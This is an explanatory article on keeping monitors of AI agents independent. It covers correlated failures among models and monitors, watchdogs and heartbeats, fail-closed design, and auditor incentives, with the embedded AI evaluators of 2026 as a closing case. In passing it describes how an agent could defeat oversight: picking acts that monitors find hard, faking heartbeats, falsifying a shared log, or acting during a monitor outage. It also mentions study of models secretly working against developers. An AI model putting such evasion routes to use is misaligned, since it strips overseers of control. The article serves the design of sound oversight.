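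The post considers a narrower rule, under which the auditor may drop an objection only if the actor supplies evidence that answers it or the auditor openly withdraws the requirement and explains why. The post acknowledges that even this may be too strict, since a new argument about old facts is sometimes right. A simpler precaution is to keep the auditor's first verdict on record so that a reviewer can see when and why it changed. The timing of a first judgement also matters for human reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which people who had to form a judgement before seeing a machine's answer relied on that answer less.

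### Why separate work fails together

Two monitors can make the same mistake even if nobody influences either of them. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in the 1980s, in a model of systems where several teams separately write versions of the same program. Such a system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority's answer, in the hope that teams that never confer will make unrelated mistakes.

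Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if a team chosen at random writes it. Two teams that work separately both produce versions that fail on this input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the software will receive gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The squared mean is how often the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separate versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost always more often.

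Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and make a version fail half the time, while the other 99% make it fail 0.5% of the time. The average failure rate is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995

or about 1%. Squaring that gives a predicted joint rate of about 0.0001. The actual joint rate is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

which is some 25 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs. The teams have not copied each other, but when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the other version has failed too rises from 1% to about 25%.

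Further versions help much less than their number suggests.

| Number of versions | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3,200 |

After the second version, each additional version only halves the joint failure rate, because every version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input.

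The same formula applies to monitors if an input is an act of misbehaviour and a failure is a miss. But it assumes that acts arrive at random. An overseen party that knows which acts are hard to judge can choose only those. If each of two monitors has a 50% chance of missing such an act, both will miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of what the party does.

A designer can do better by choosing monitors that find different things hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general formula for a builder that makes a mistake with probability b(x) and a checker that misses it with probability t(x):

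P(mistake escapes) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if the two have trouble with the same inputs. If b and t are identical, it becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It can also be negative, a possibility that Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller explored in later work. In the example, suppose the checker also has one hard input in a hundred, but none that the builder also finds hard. The escape rate falls to about 0.000075, a quarter lower than it would be under independence and about 34 times lower than when the two share hard inputs.

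### From 27 programmers to 48 coding agents

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence task. After the programs passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran them on the same inputs and recorded which ones failed.

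If programs fail independently, their individual failure rates determine how often two or more should fail on the same input. For instance, if each of 27 programs failed on one input in a thousand, about 345 of a million tests would produce shared failures by chance, and the number would rarely exceed 400. Knight and Leveson observed far more shared failures than a calculation of this kind predicted.

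*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira et al., 2026) attributes the shared failures to similar readings of ambiguous specifications, common design choices and similar ways of reasoning. The programmers could have learned the same habits without talking to each other.

Two 2026 studies tested whether AI models do any better. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs that were written by AI coding agents and passed the original kind of acceptance test. They kept the original definition of failure and main statistical test. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 23 models wrote the programs in three programming languages, and the programs often failed together, mainly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs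 still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Nogueira and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, testing twelve models on 224 problems in five languages with three ways of prompting. According to the summary in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected from independent failures. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt, so changing the model is a better way to get diversity than rewording the prompt.

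Both studies were preprints awaiting peer review when *Builder, Defender, Breaker* described them. In both, several versions did better than one, which supports a modest case for redundancy but does not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates to calculate how safe the combination is.

### AI models that judge AI models

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, but the check is weak where both models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of similarity based on how much two models' mistakes overlap. The measure corrects for chance, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on about 90% of questions, and that agreement does not show whether they share blind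 spots.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Earlier research had found that models recognise and favour their own writing. The newer result is more troubling for oversight, because having a similar model judge a model's work, instead of the model itself, may leave some of the bias in place.

They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models become more capable, people find it harder to spot their errors and have more reason to use another model to check them, but that second model also becomes less likely to notice what the first got wrong. The finding covers models available by early 2025. Similarity may not keep rising, and a developer could select or train a monitor to make different mistakes from the model it checks.

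Buying the monitor from another company may achieve little as a precaution. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that vendors train on much of the same public material, sometimes build on the same underlying model, and test against the same benchmarks. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs contained security flaws and that the models made broadly the same kinds of error.

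The article therefore proposes measuring a pair's independence with what it calls the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = observed escape rate ÷ (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate)

A tester measures the checker's miss rate by planting flaws that did not come from the builder. Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of planted flaws. If the two fail independently, a flaw should escape in 2% of tasks. If flaws actually escape in 6%, then ρ, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, is 3. The checker is missing 60% of the builder's flaws, compared with 20% of the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the checker is better at catching this builder's flaws than planted ones.

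This measurement is so far only a proposal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no value of ρ for any pair, and it presents its central claim as a hypothesis: models from one source will fail together when they write, defend and test the same software. If the planted flaws are easier to find than the builder's natural mistakes, ρ will be high even for a checker with no special blind spot for that builder. Anyone relying on a measured value also has to repeat the test whenever either model changes.

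Checks that do not use an AI model are a promising source of independence. A program that tests whether software writes outside its allotted memory follows fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's tendencies. However, it checks only for the faults its designers anticipated and does not test whether the software does what its users need. If the specification is wrong, the software can still pass every check against it. A human reviewer can question the specification, but may lose some independence by reading the model's explanation first.

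### Why another monitor may add almost nothing

When several monitors each give a noisy reading, averaging them normally cancels much of the noise. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate how much of this benefit survives if the monitors' errors are related. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two is r, the average of N readings has an error variance of

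σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. If r is 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60% of one monitor's, whereas five unrelated monitors would reduce it to 20%. A hundred monitors reduce it only to 50.5%. However many monitors the owner adds, they never reduce the variance more than two unrelated monitors would. In general, the limit is equivalent to 1/r unrelated monitors.

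Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a fifth monitor that reads the same audit log as the other four. If someone falsifies the log, all five are wrong. A monitor with a different source of evidence would be more useful than the fifth, because it would be less likely to make the same errors as the other four.

The result comes from a simplified mathematical model with illustrative numbers, so it doesn't estimate r for real monitors. In this model, shared error slows detection but does not make it impossible, because monitors that keep taking readings can still build up evidence.

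Averaging the monitors' readings is also risky when someone may have compromised a few of the monitors. One false reading, if extreme enough, can move an average as far as the attacker likes. The median, or middle reading, stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half of the monitors are compromised. Nagaraj and Lee note that using the median sacrifices some precision. When there are many monitors, all honest and with unrelated errors, the median needs about 57% more of them than the average to be equally precise. The median offers no protection when every monitor reads the same false log.

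Some misbehaviour does not affect anything the monitors measure. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, several monitors count how often a coding agent deletes or overwrites files, but none records which files. If the agent switches from scratch files to the company's main code but deletes and overwrites files at the same rate, the readings stay the same. More counters, faster checks and better instruments would miss the change, but a single monitor that recorded which files were affected could catch it.

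A successful safety control can similarly hide evidence. If a gate blocks an agent's harmful actions, a monitor that looks only at the results finds nothing wrong, even if the agent keeps trying. Nagaraj and Lee therefore have their monitors watch what the agent attempts, before the gate acts on it.

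## Keeping the monitor alive when the system it protects fails

Even a monitor with good evidence and sound judgement is useless if the failure it is meant to catch also disables it. This usually happens because the two share a part, such as a power supply. A program that reports network faults over the network cannot report that the network is down. A monitor that relies on the clock of the system it watches will not detect a missed deadline if that clock stops.

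A monitor can sometimes safely share a part with the AI agent it watches. If one crash stops both, the agent can do no further harm unmonitored. Failures are dangerous when they disable the monitor but leave something harmful running, so a designer needs to know what would keep running if each shared part failed.

### Watchdog timers

Many computers have to recover from faults without anyone nearby to restart them, such as those in cars, medical devices and spacecraft. A watchdog timer does this for them:

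1. A counter with its own clock counts down from, say, one second.
2. While the software is working normally, it sends a signal several times a second that puts the counter back to the start.
3. If the software hangs, the signals stop.
4. The counter reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer.

A healthy system has to keep signalling the timer, so a missing signal indicates a failure. The timer can therefore detect the failure without identifying its cause or relying on the failed software to report it.

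Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, reviews the watchdog timers that chip makers offered and finds most of them too easy to defeat. Many are inside the processor, where software can change their settings. A crashed program often jumps to a random place in its code and keeps executing instructions, one of which may switch off the timer. Ganssle advises designers to assume that such code "runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity", so a timer that protects against accidents needs some of the same defences as one that protects against interference. One chip lets software set up the timer only once after each start, which stops a crashed program from switching it off later. But the chip also lets software change the address where the processor begins after a restart, so the restart may not bring back a working program.

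A timer inside the processor usually shares the processor's clock. If a bad solder joint stops that clock, the countdown stops too, and the timer never restarts the processor.

The watchdog can also fail because the routine that resets it keeps running after the main program has hung. Suppose a car's computer runs one task for the throttle and another for the display, while a third resets the watchdog's timer every tenth of a second. If the throttle task hangs, the third task keeps resetting the timer, so the computer never restarts. To prevent this, designers have each task set a flag when it completes a cycle. The routine resets the timer only if every flag is set, and then clears them all. If the throttle task hangs, its flag stays unset, the timer runs out, and the computer restarts.

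A runaway program could still send the reset signal by chance. Some timers therefore accept the signal only within a narrow window of time, because a runaway program is unlikely to keep sending it at the right moments.

Ganssle also describes a steel mill's thickness gauge that measured hot metal with gamma rays. When faulty hardware crashed the software, the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed program was still running, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the beam's path. Putting a system into a safe state is not enough if the failed software can take it out again.

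Restarts can also hide a fault from the people who need to fix it. In one product, the watchdog restarted the processor up to several thousand times a second, and customers noticed only that the product had become slow. Ganssle recommends a warning light or other visible sign, and a record of what the system was doing when the timer ran out.

### The loss of Clementine's fuel

The Clementine spacecraft spent two months mapping the Moon in early 1994 and then left for an asteroid. On 7 May, according to NASA, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire until it had used up all the propellant. This left the spacecraft tumbling at about 80 revolutions a minute, and it never reached the asteroid.

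The spacecraft's designers had written a program to cut off any thruster firing that went on too long, but it ran on the computer that failed. Cheng and Smith (2007), in *Learning from Other People's Mistakes*, report that the computer froze immediately after a command to fire a thruster, so the cut-off could not run. Ganssle adds that controllers on the ground spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect on the frozen computer. By the time a hardware reset closed the valves, the fuel was almost gone. The processor had a built-in watchdog timer, but the project had left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer.

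Ganssle thinks the computer turned on the thrusters after it had hung, while Cheng and Smith say it sent the command before. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) describes a very similar case without naming the spacecraft. The engineers had written a patch for a defective countdown timer but left it out of a software upload. They had also planned an independent watchdog but never built it because they were short of resources. Cheng and Smith similarly say that Clementine's team had prepared patches but not uploaded them. In every account, no device outside the failed software was ready to shut the valve.

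Clementine's software team later wished they had used a watchdog, but warned that a simple timer might not have caught this failure. The mission already had other weaknesses. The computer had needed about 16 hardware resets from the ground, and the Space Studies Board's *Mission Implementation* reports that Clementine launched before its software was fully written and tested, and that the operations team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping.

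Cheng and Smith contrast Clementine with NEAR, a later asteroid mission whose engineers learned from the loss that the cut-off should be hard-wired. In their account, NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog instantly cut off each firing. But in the official review, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999) found that the spacecraft still lost 29 kilograms of fuel and was out of contact for 27 hours. They could not fully explain why its automatic protections took so long to bring it back under control, and thought the protections might have prolonged the trouble. NEAR's survival is therefore only modest evidence for hard-wired watchdogs.

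The review is better evidence of what happens when a recorder shares its system's power supply. As NEAR turned away from the Sun, its solar panels produced less electricity, and a low-voltage cut-off switched off the data recorder, which lost everything it held. Investigators then took about six weeks to reconstruct the sequence of events from fragments in the processors' memories.

### What a shared failure costs

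Engineers often protect a dangerous process with two channels, each a complete set of parts that can detect trouble and act on it. The beta-factor model estimates how often both will fail at once. It takes the probability p that one channel fails when needed, and assumes that a fraction β of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every channel. The rest are independent. For two channels,

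P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each channel fails once in 100 demands. If 10% of failures are shared, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

or about once in 925, compared with once in 10,000 if all failures were independent. More than nine-tenths of the probability comes from the shared failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
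|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,690 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 485 | 1 in 500 |

When β is 10%, adding a third channel hardly changes the result, but cutting β to 1% makes a double failure more than five times rarer. The owner would do better to give the second channel its own power supply than to buy a third channel that shares the existing supply.

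The same reasoning applies to a machine and its monitor. Suppose the monitor is down 0.1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the machine, but 5% of the machine's failures also disable it. The monitor will then be down during about 5.1% of the machine's failures, some 50 times as many as you would expect from its uptime record.

The model's weak point is β, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Engineers usually estimate it by judging how well the design separates the channels, and they can miss a connection. Cheng and Smith describe WIRE, a space telescope with two safeguards against firing its explosive release devices too early. One chip controlled both safeguards. When it powered up, it unexpectedly switched on all its outputs and defeated both, so β for that fault was 100%. The telescope's cover opened, and the coolant escaped during the first orbit.

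Identical backups have a similar problem. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, leftover software produced an error that the control system treated as a hardware fault. The system switched to the backup unit, which had the same error and also shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself.

### What the functional-safety standards require

Industrial safety standards deal with these dependencies directly. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both treat the equipment that runs a process separately from the equipment that makes it safe when something goes wrong.

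For example, a controller might keep a storage tank half full by adjusting the inlet valve, while a safety system shuts off the flow if the level gets too high. If both read the same sensor and it sticks at "half full", the controller keeps filling the tank and the safety system doesn't shut off the flow, so the same fault creates the danger and disables the protection.

IEC 61511 requires enough separation that the control system cannot compromise the safety system. Designers may still share a sensor or valve between the two systems if they analyse what happens when it fails and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also account for common-cause failures when they claim a level of reliability, and IEC 61508 includes a beta-factor method for doing so.

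The standards deal mainly with accidental faults, so an AI developer who borrows their approach would need to be stricter than a refinery about parts the monitor shares with the system it protects, at least those the agent can reach.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its alarms had stopped working.

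FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that sounded an alarm when a power line failed or came under strain. Shortly after 2 p.m. the alarm software stalled, and nothing warned the operators that it had. Because they received no alarms, they assumed the grid was in good order.

The main server failed within the hour, and the system automatically moved its programs to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup server soon failed too. Technicians received automatic messages about the servers and restarted them, but this did not restore the alarms, and the technicians did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

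Just after 3 p.m., a major transmission line sagged into a tree and shut down. Two more lines failed over the next 40 minutes, each adding to the load on the rest. People outside the company phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators had no alarms to confirm the reports and were slow to believe them. The regional coordinator might have noticed the problem, but its own tool for analysing the state of the grid was out of action for much of the afternoon, for an unrelated reason. Soon after 4 p.m. another important line failed, and the collapse spread across the region within minutes.

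Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators roughly an hour to act. The task force concluded that cutting off enough customers around Cleveland in time could have kept the blackout from spreading. The software did not bring down the lines, though, and FirstEnergy had other failings, including poor tree-trimming.

A regular test alarm, with a separate device to raise an alert if it did not arrive, would have exposed the stalled program within minutes. The coordinator's broken tool is harder to guard against because it had no common cause with FirstEnergy's failure, and independent monitors are sometimes down at the same time by chance.

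### A status page that failed with its service

On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services stopped working around the world because a program called Service Control crashed. The program checks that each request to a service has permission and is within the customer's limits. A policy entry with blank fields caused the crash, and Google's systems had copied the entry worldwide within seconds.

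Google announces outages on a status page. The company acknowledged in its account of the incident that the same outage took down the infrastructure behind this page, delaying the first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud and lost it at the same time as the services it watched. Google promised to keep its monitoring and communications working even when the rest of its cloud is down.

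A customer can't fix the provider's status page, but can run a small monitor with another provider. That monitor also needs a way to send alerts that doesn't depend on the first provider. If it detects the outage but sends the warning through the customer's email, which runs on the failed service, the warning won't get through.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat extends the idea of the watchdog timer to systems that run on many machines. Each program sends a regular signal to a server elsewhere, and the server raises an alarm when the signals stop. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format for AI agents:

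1. An agent registers with a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from once a second to once every five minutes.
2. If the server hears nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and tells everyone who subscribes to its reports.
3. The agent's last known task stays on display, marked as stale, because the server can't know whether it is still true.
4. The server may then contact the agent directly. If the agent answers, the fault probably lies in its reporting and not in the agent itself.

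The length of the wait is a compromise between detecting failures quickly and avoiding false alarms. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the server detects a failure after 25 seconds of silence. With one every five minutes, it takes 12 and a half minutes, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, an agent on a 10-second interval will lose two in a row a little less than once a day, so an operator with 100 agents would get about 85 false alarms a day. Waiting one more interval would reduce that to about one a day. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the actual numbers could be quite different.

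Heartbeats have the same weakness as a watchdog whose reset routine keeps running after its program has stopped. An agent can send them from a separate part of its code while its real work has stopped. Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending them from the agent's main working loop, with a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step. If the agent has work in progress but the counter stops rising, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks waiting for a person's approval don't count as work in progress, since the agent isn't expected to advance them.

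None of this detects a lying agent, because, as Gosmar and colleagues point out, a compromised agent can send valid heartbeats and a rising counter indefinitely. Their protocol accepts reports about an agent from other sources, such as a guardrail or a human operator, and does not let the agent cancel restrictions they have imposed.

### A second monitor somewhere else

The monitor itself should send heartbeats too, and where it runs determines which failures it survives. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare several positions for a "sentinel", an agent that monitors other agents' messages:

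- A sentinel that runs beside one agent, on the same host, can check messages quickly. But it depends on that host, so a shortage of memory could shut down the sentinel while the agent keeps working.
- A sentinel that every message has to pass through can block the bad ones. Unless its designers provide spare capacity, all communication may stop if it fails.
- A sentinel that listens from elsewhere does not interrupt anything when it fails, and a fault on an agent's host need not affect it. However, it can only raise an alert after a message has gone out.

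Gosmar and Dahl suggest combining these positions. A gate close to the agent can prevent harm, and a listener on different infrastructure can detect when the gate has failed. The two should not share a power supply, a network connection or an administrator's account, or one failure could disable both.

Two monitors can also watch each other, so a third isn't needed to watch them both. But if the connection between them breaks, each will treat the other as failed. That is harmless if they only raise alarms. If each can restart the system or take control of it, both may try to do so at once, so designers usually require outside confirmation before either acts.

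### Stopping or carrying on without the monitor

When a monitor is known to be down, the system it watches can either stop, which engineers call failing closed, or carry on unwatched, which they call failing open. An electric door lock that fails closed in a power cut keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire, while one that fails open lets everyone through.

If outages are accidental, the choice depends on what each kind of failure costs. Take again a monitor that is down for 88 hours a year. Suppose stopping the agent costs £500 an hour, and that once in every 1,000 hours the agent makes a mistake the monitor would have blocked.

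| Cost of each mistake | Yearly cost of failing closed | Yearly cost of failing open |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £44,000 | £8,800 |
| £500,000 | £44,000 | £44,000 |
| £1,000,000 | £44,000 | £88,000 |

This calculation does not apply to an agent that can cause an outage or wait for one. Failing closed is much safer against such an agent, because disabling the monitor also stops the agent from acting. But failing closed also lets outsiders stop the system by disabling its monitor. If the monitor is unreliable, staff who are tired of stoppages may bypass it.

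The Google outage showed the harm that failing closed can do. Requests could not proceed without Service Control, so its crash stopped services that were otherwise healthy. Google said afterwards that it would redesign the program to fail open, so that a failed check would no longer block requests. Failing open may be sensible for a check on whether a customer has used up a quota, but it would be reckless for a check on whether an AI agent may delete a company's records.

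For some systems, stopping is dangerous. A pacemaker cannot wait for its software to restart, and Ganssle suggests backup hardware that supplies a few beats in the meantime. The problem also arises with AI agents that control robots. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that blocking a message has no physical effects, while a robot's actions can end in a collision or a dropped object that no command will reverse. A robot arm that loses power when its monitor fails may drop what it is carrying.

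Qin and colleagues put the checks in a separate layer between the agent and the robot, and tested this in 1,000 randomised simulations. The layer intercepted 96% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22%. Methods that checked an action only before it began blocked forbidden actions about as well, but they detected none of the problems that arose later, while the separate layer detected 61%.

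These results suggest that the right response depends on which part of the monitoring has failed. If the check on new actions is down, the robot can finish its current movement and start nothing else. If the part that watches movements in progress is down, even a permitted action may go wrong unnoticed, so the robot should end the movement as safely as it can. Qin and colleagues mention an older design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, thoroughly checked controller can take over from a more capable but less thoroughly checked one. Such a controller could lower the load and park the arm, provided it does not depend on the part that failed.

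In the Agent Status Protocol, Gosmar and colleagues recommend a middle course for software agents. When a sentinel stalls or becomes unreachable, the coordinating agent should treat the gap itself as a governance event, for example by reducing the permissions of every agent the sentinel was watching until the sentinel returns. An agent might still be able to read files and draft documents, but not send payments or delete anything. This avoids most of the disruption of a complete stop and prevents actions that nobody can undo.

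The protocol is an early proposal, published for comment in October 2026, and its rule for silent sentinels is a recommendation. The rule mentions sentinels that become unreachable or stall, but not ones that sign off properly, perhaps for maintenance. A sentinel that signs off counts as offline, and the server stops checking for its heartbeats. The agents it watched are then as unmonitored as if it had crashed, so a coordinator would need to restrict them in that case too.

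The coordinator must also be running to impose the restriction. If one network failure cuts off both the sentinel and the coordinator, the agents could keep their full permissions. It is more reliable to give each agent permissions that expire after a minute or so unless a working monitor renews them, because no one then has to send a command to restrict the agent. But any network fault lasting longer than a minute will interrupt the agent's work, even when both the agent and its monitor are working properly.

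## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the monitor

A monitor may keep quiet about an unwelcome finding if reporting it would mean losing its next contract. The best experiment on this problem took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many factories had to submit regular environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid an outside auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and reported the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

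Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the terms for a randomly chosen group of factories:

- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who came from a random draw.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
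- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings were.

The other factories kept the old system, under which auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The new terms made false reports of compliance much rarer. Factories under the new terms also polluted less, presumably because they expected honest readings to get them into trouble with the regulator.

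Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

### Why one reform may not be enough

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. A hypothetical example illustrates why that is hard to work out. An auditor visits a factory that exceeds the limit, and knows that reporting it would cost £3,000 in future fees on average, because the factory might hire someone else. Taking a proper measurement also costs £600 more than inventing one. If the regulator discovers a false report, the auditor loses £20,000. The regulator normally discovers 2% of false reports, but would discover 10% with back-checks.

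| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses, no back-checks | £3,600 | £400 | No |
| Random assignment, no back-checks | £600 | £400 | No |
| Factory chooses, back-checks | £3,600 | £2,000 | No |
| Random assignment and back-checks | £600 | £2,000 | Yes |

Neither reform changes this auditor's behaviour by itself, but the two together do, so the improvement can't be divided between them. With other numbers, one reform might have been enough. A government that copied only the random assignment from Gujarat would be guessing that it was enough on its own.

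The results may also depend on the setting. Technicians can check an auditor's work by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but it is much harder to check an evaluator's judgement that an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

### Protecting public watchdogs

Governments face the same problem when they set up bodies to audit themselves. INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, set out the protections such bodies need in its Lima Declaration of 1977 and its Mexico Declaration of 2007. The Lima Declaration accepts that a state body can never be completely independent of the state, but calls for audit bodies to have the independence they need to do their work.

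The table compares the main protections with those of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government agencies who investigate waste, fraud and abuse.

| Protection | What the declarations ask for | US inspectors general |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Rules in law that keep the head independent of the government | At larger agencies, the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Tenure | Long fixed terms and protection from removal | No fixed term, and the president can remove them after notifying Congress |
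| Budget | Enough money, which the auditor can request directly from the legislature | A separate line in the president's budget, with a right to tell Congress if it is too small |
| Access | Unrestricted access to the information the auditor needs | A broad legal right to the agency's records |
| Publication | Freedom to decide what to report and when | Regular reports to Congress, most of them public |

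The declarations concern national audit offices, so inspectors general were never meant to meet them in full. America's national audit office, the Government Accountability Office, comes closer to meeting them. Its head serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president alone.

The weak point in the table is tenure. In January 2025, a few days into his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal district judge, Ana Reyes, held that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

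The notice rule allows a president to remove an inspector general, but it is supposed to make him do it openly and give Congress a month to object. That helps only if Congress is willing to act. The rule also does little to protect the independence of the successor, who is nominated by the same president and knows why the job is vacant.

There are good reasons to let somebody dismiss a monitor, who may be incompetent or may use the office to pursue a grudge. Voters also hold the president responsible for how the government performs. But the power to dismiss doesn't have to belong to the person under investigation. A legislature or a court could hold it instead and limit dismissal to misconduct or inability to do the job.

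### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have few such rules. They mostly decide which outsiders to admit and negotiate the terms with each one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved what non-public information it could disclose.

The companies promised more in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each committed to admitting embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The case for this access is that testing the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm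 inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

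Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked for at least three things: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second test. In terms of the Gujarat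 example, an evaluator's expected loss from an honest report includes any other business the client might take away, so even an evaluator paid a modest fee can have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the client. A firm as large as Accenture can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small research group could, though.

Anthropic is paying Accenture because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the contract is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would fund its own work.

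David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But the field is so small that most people qualified to evaluate a leading AI company have probably worked with someone there, and changing a monitor's source of funding does not remove those ties.

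### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September, OpenAI set out its expectations, which included time to fix any problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary by organisation.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
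|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees its assessors may interview, and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to |
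| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the assessors and any further access, and no results on internal-only models may be published |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The first of these involves six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The fourth looks less like oversight than the others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

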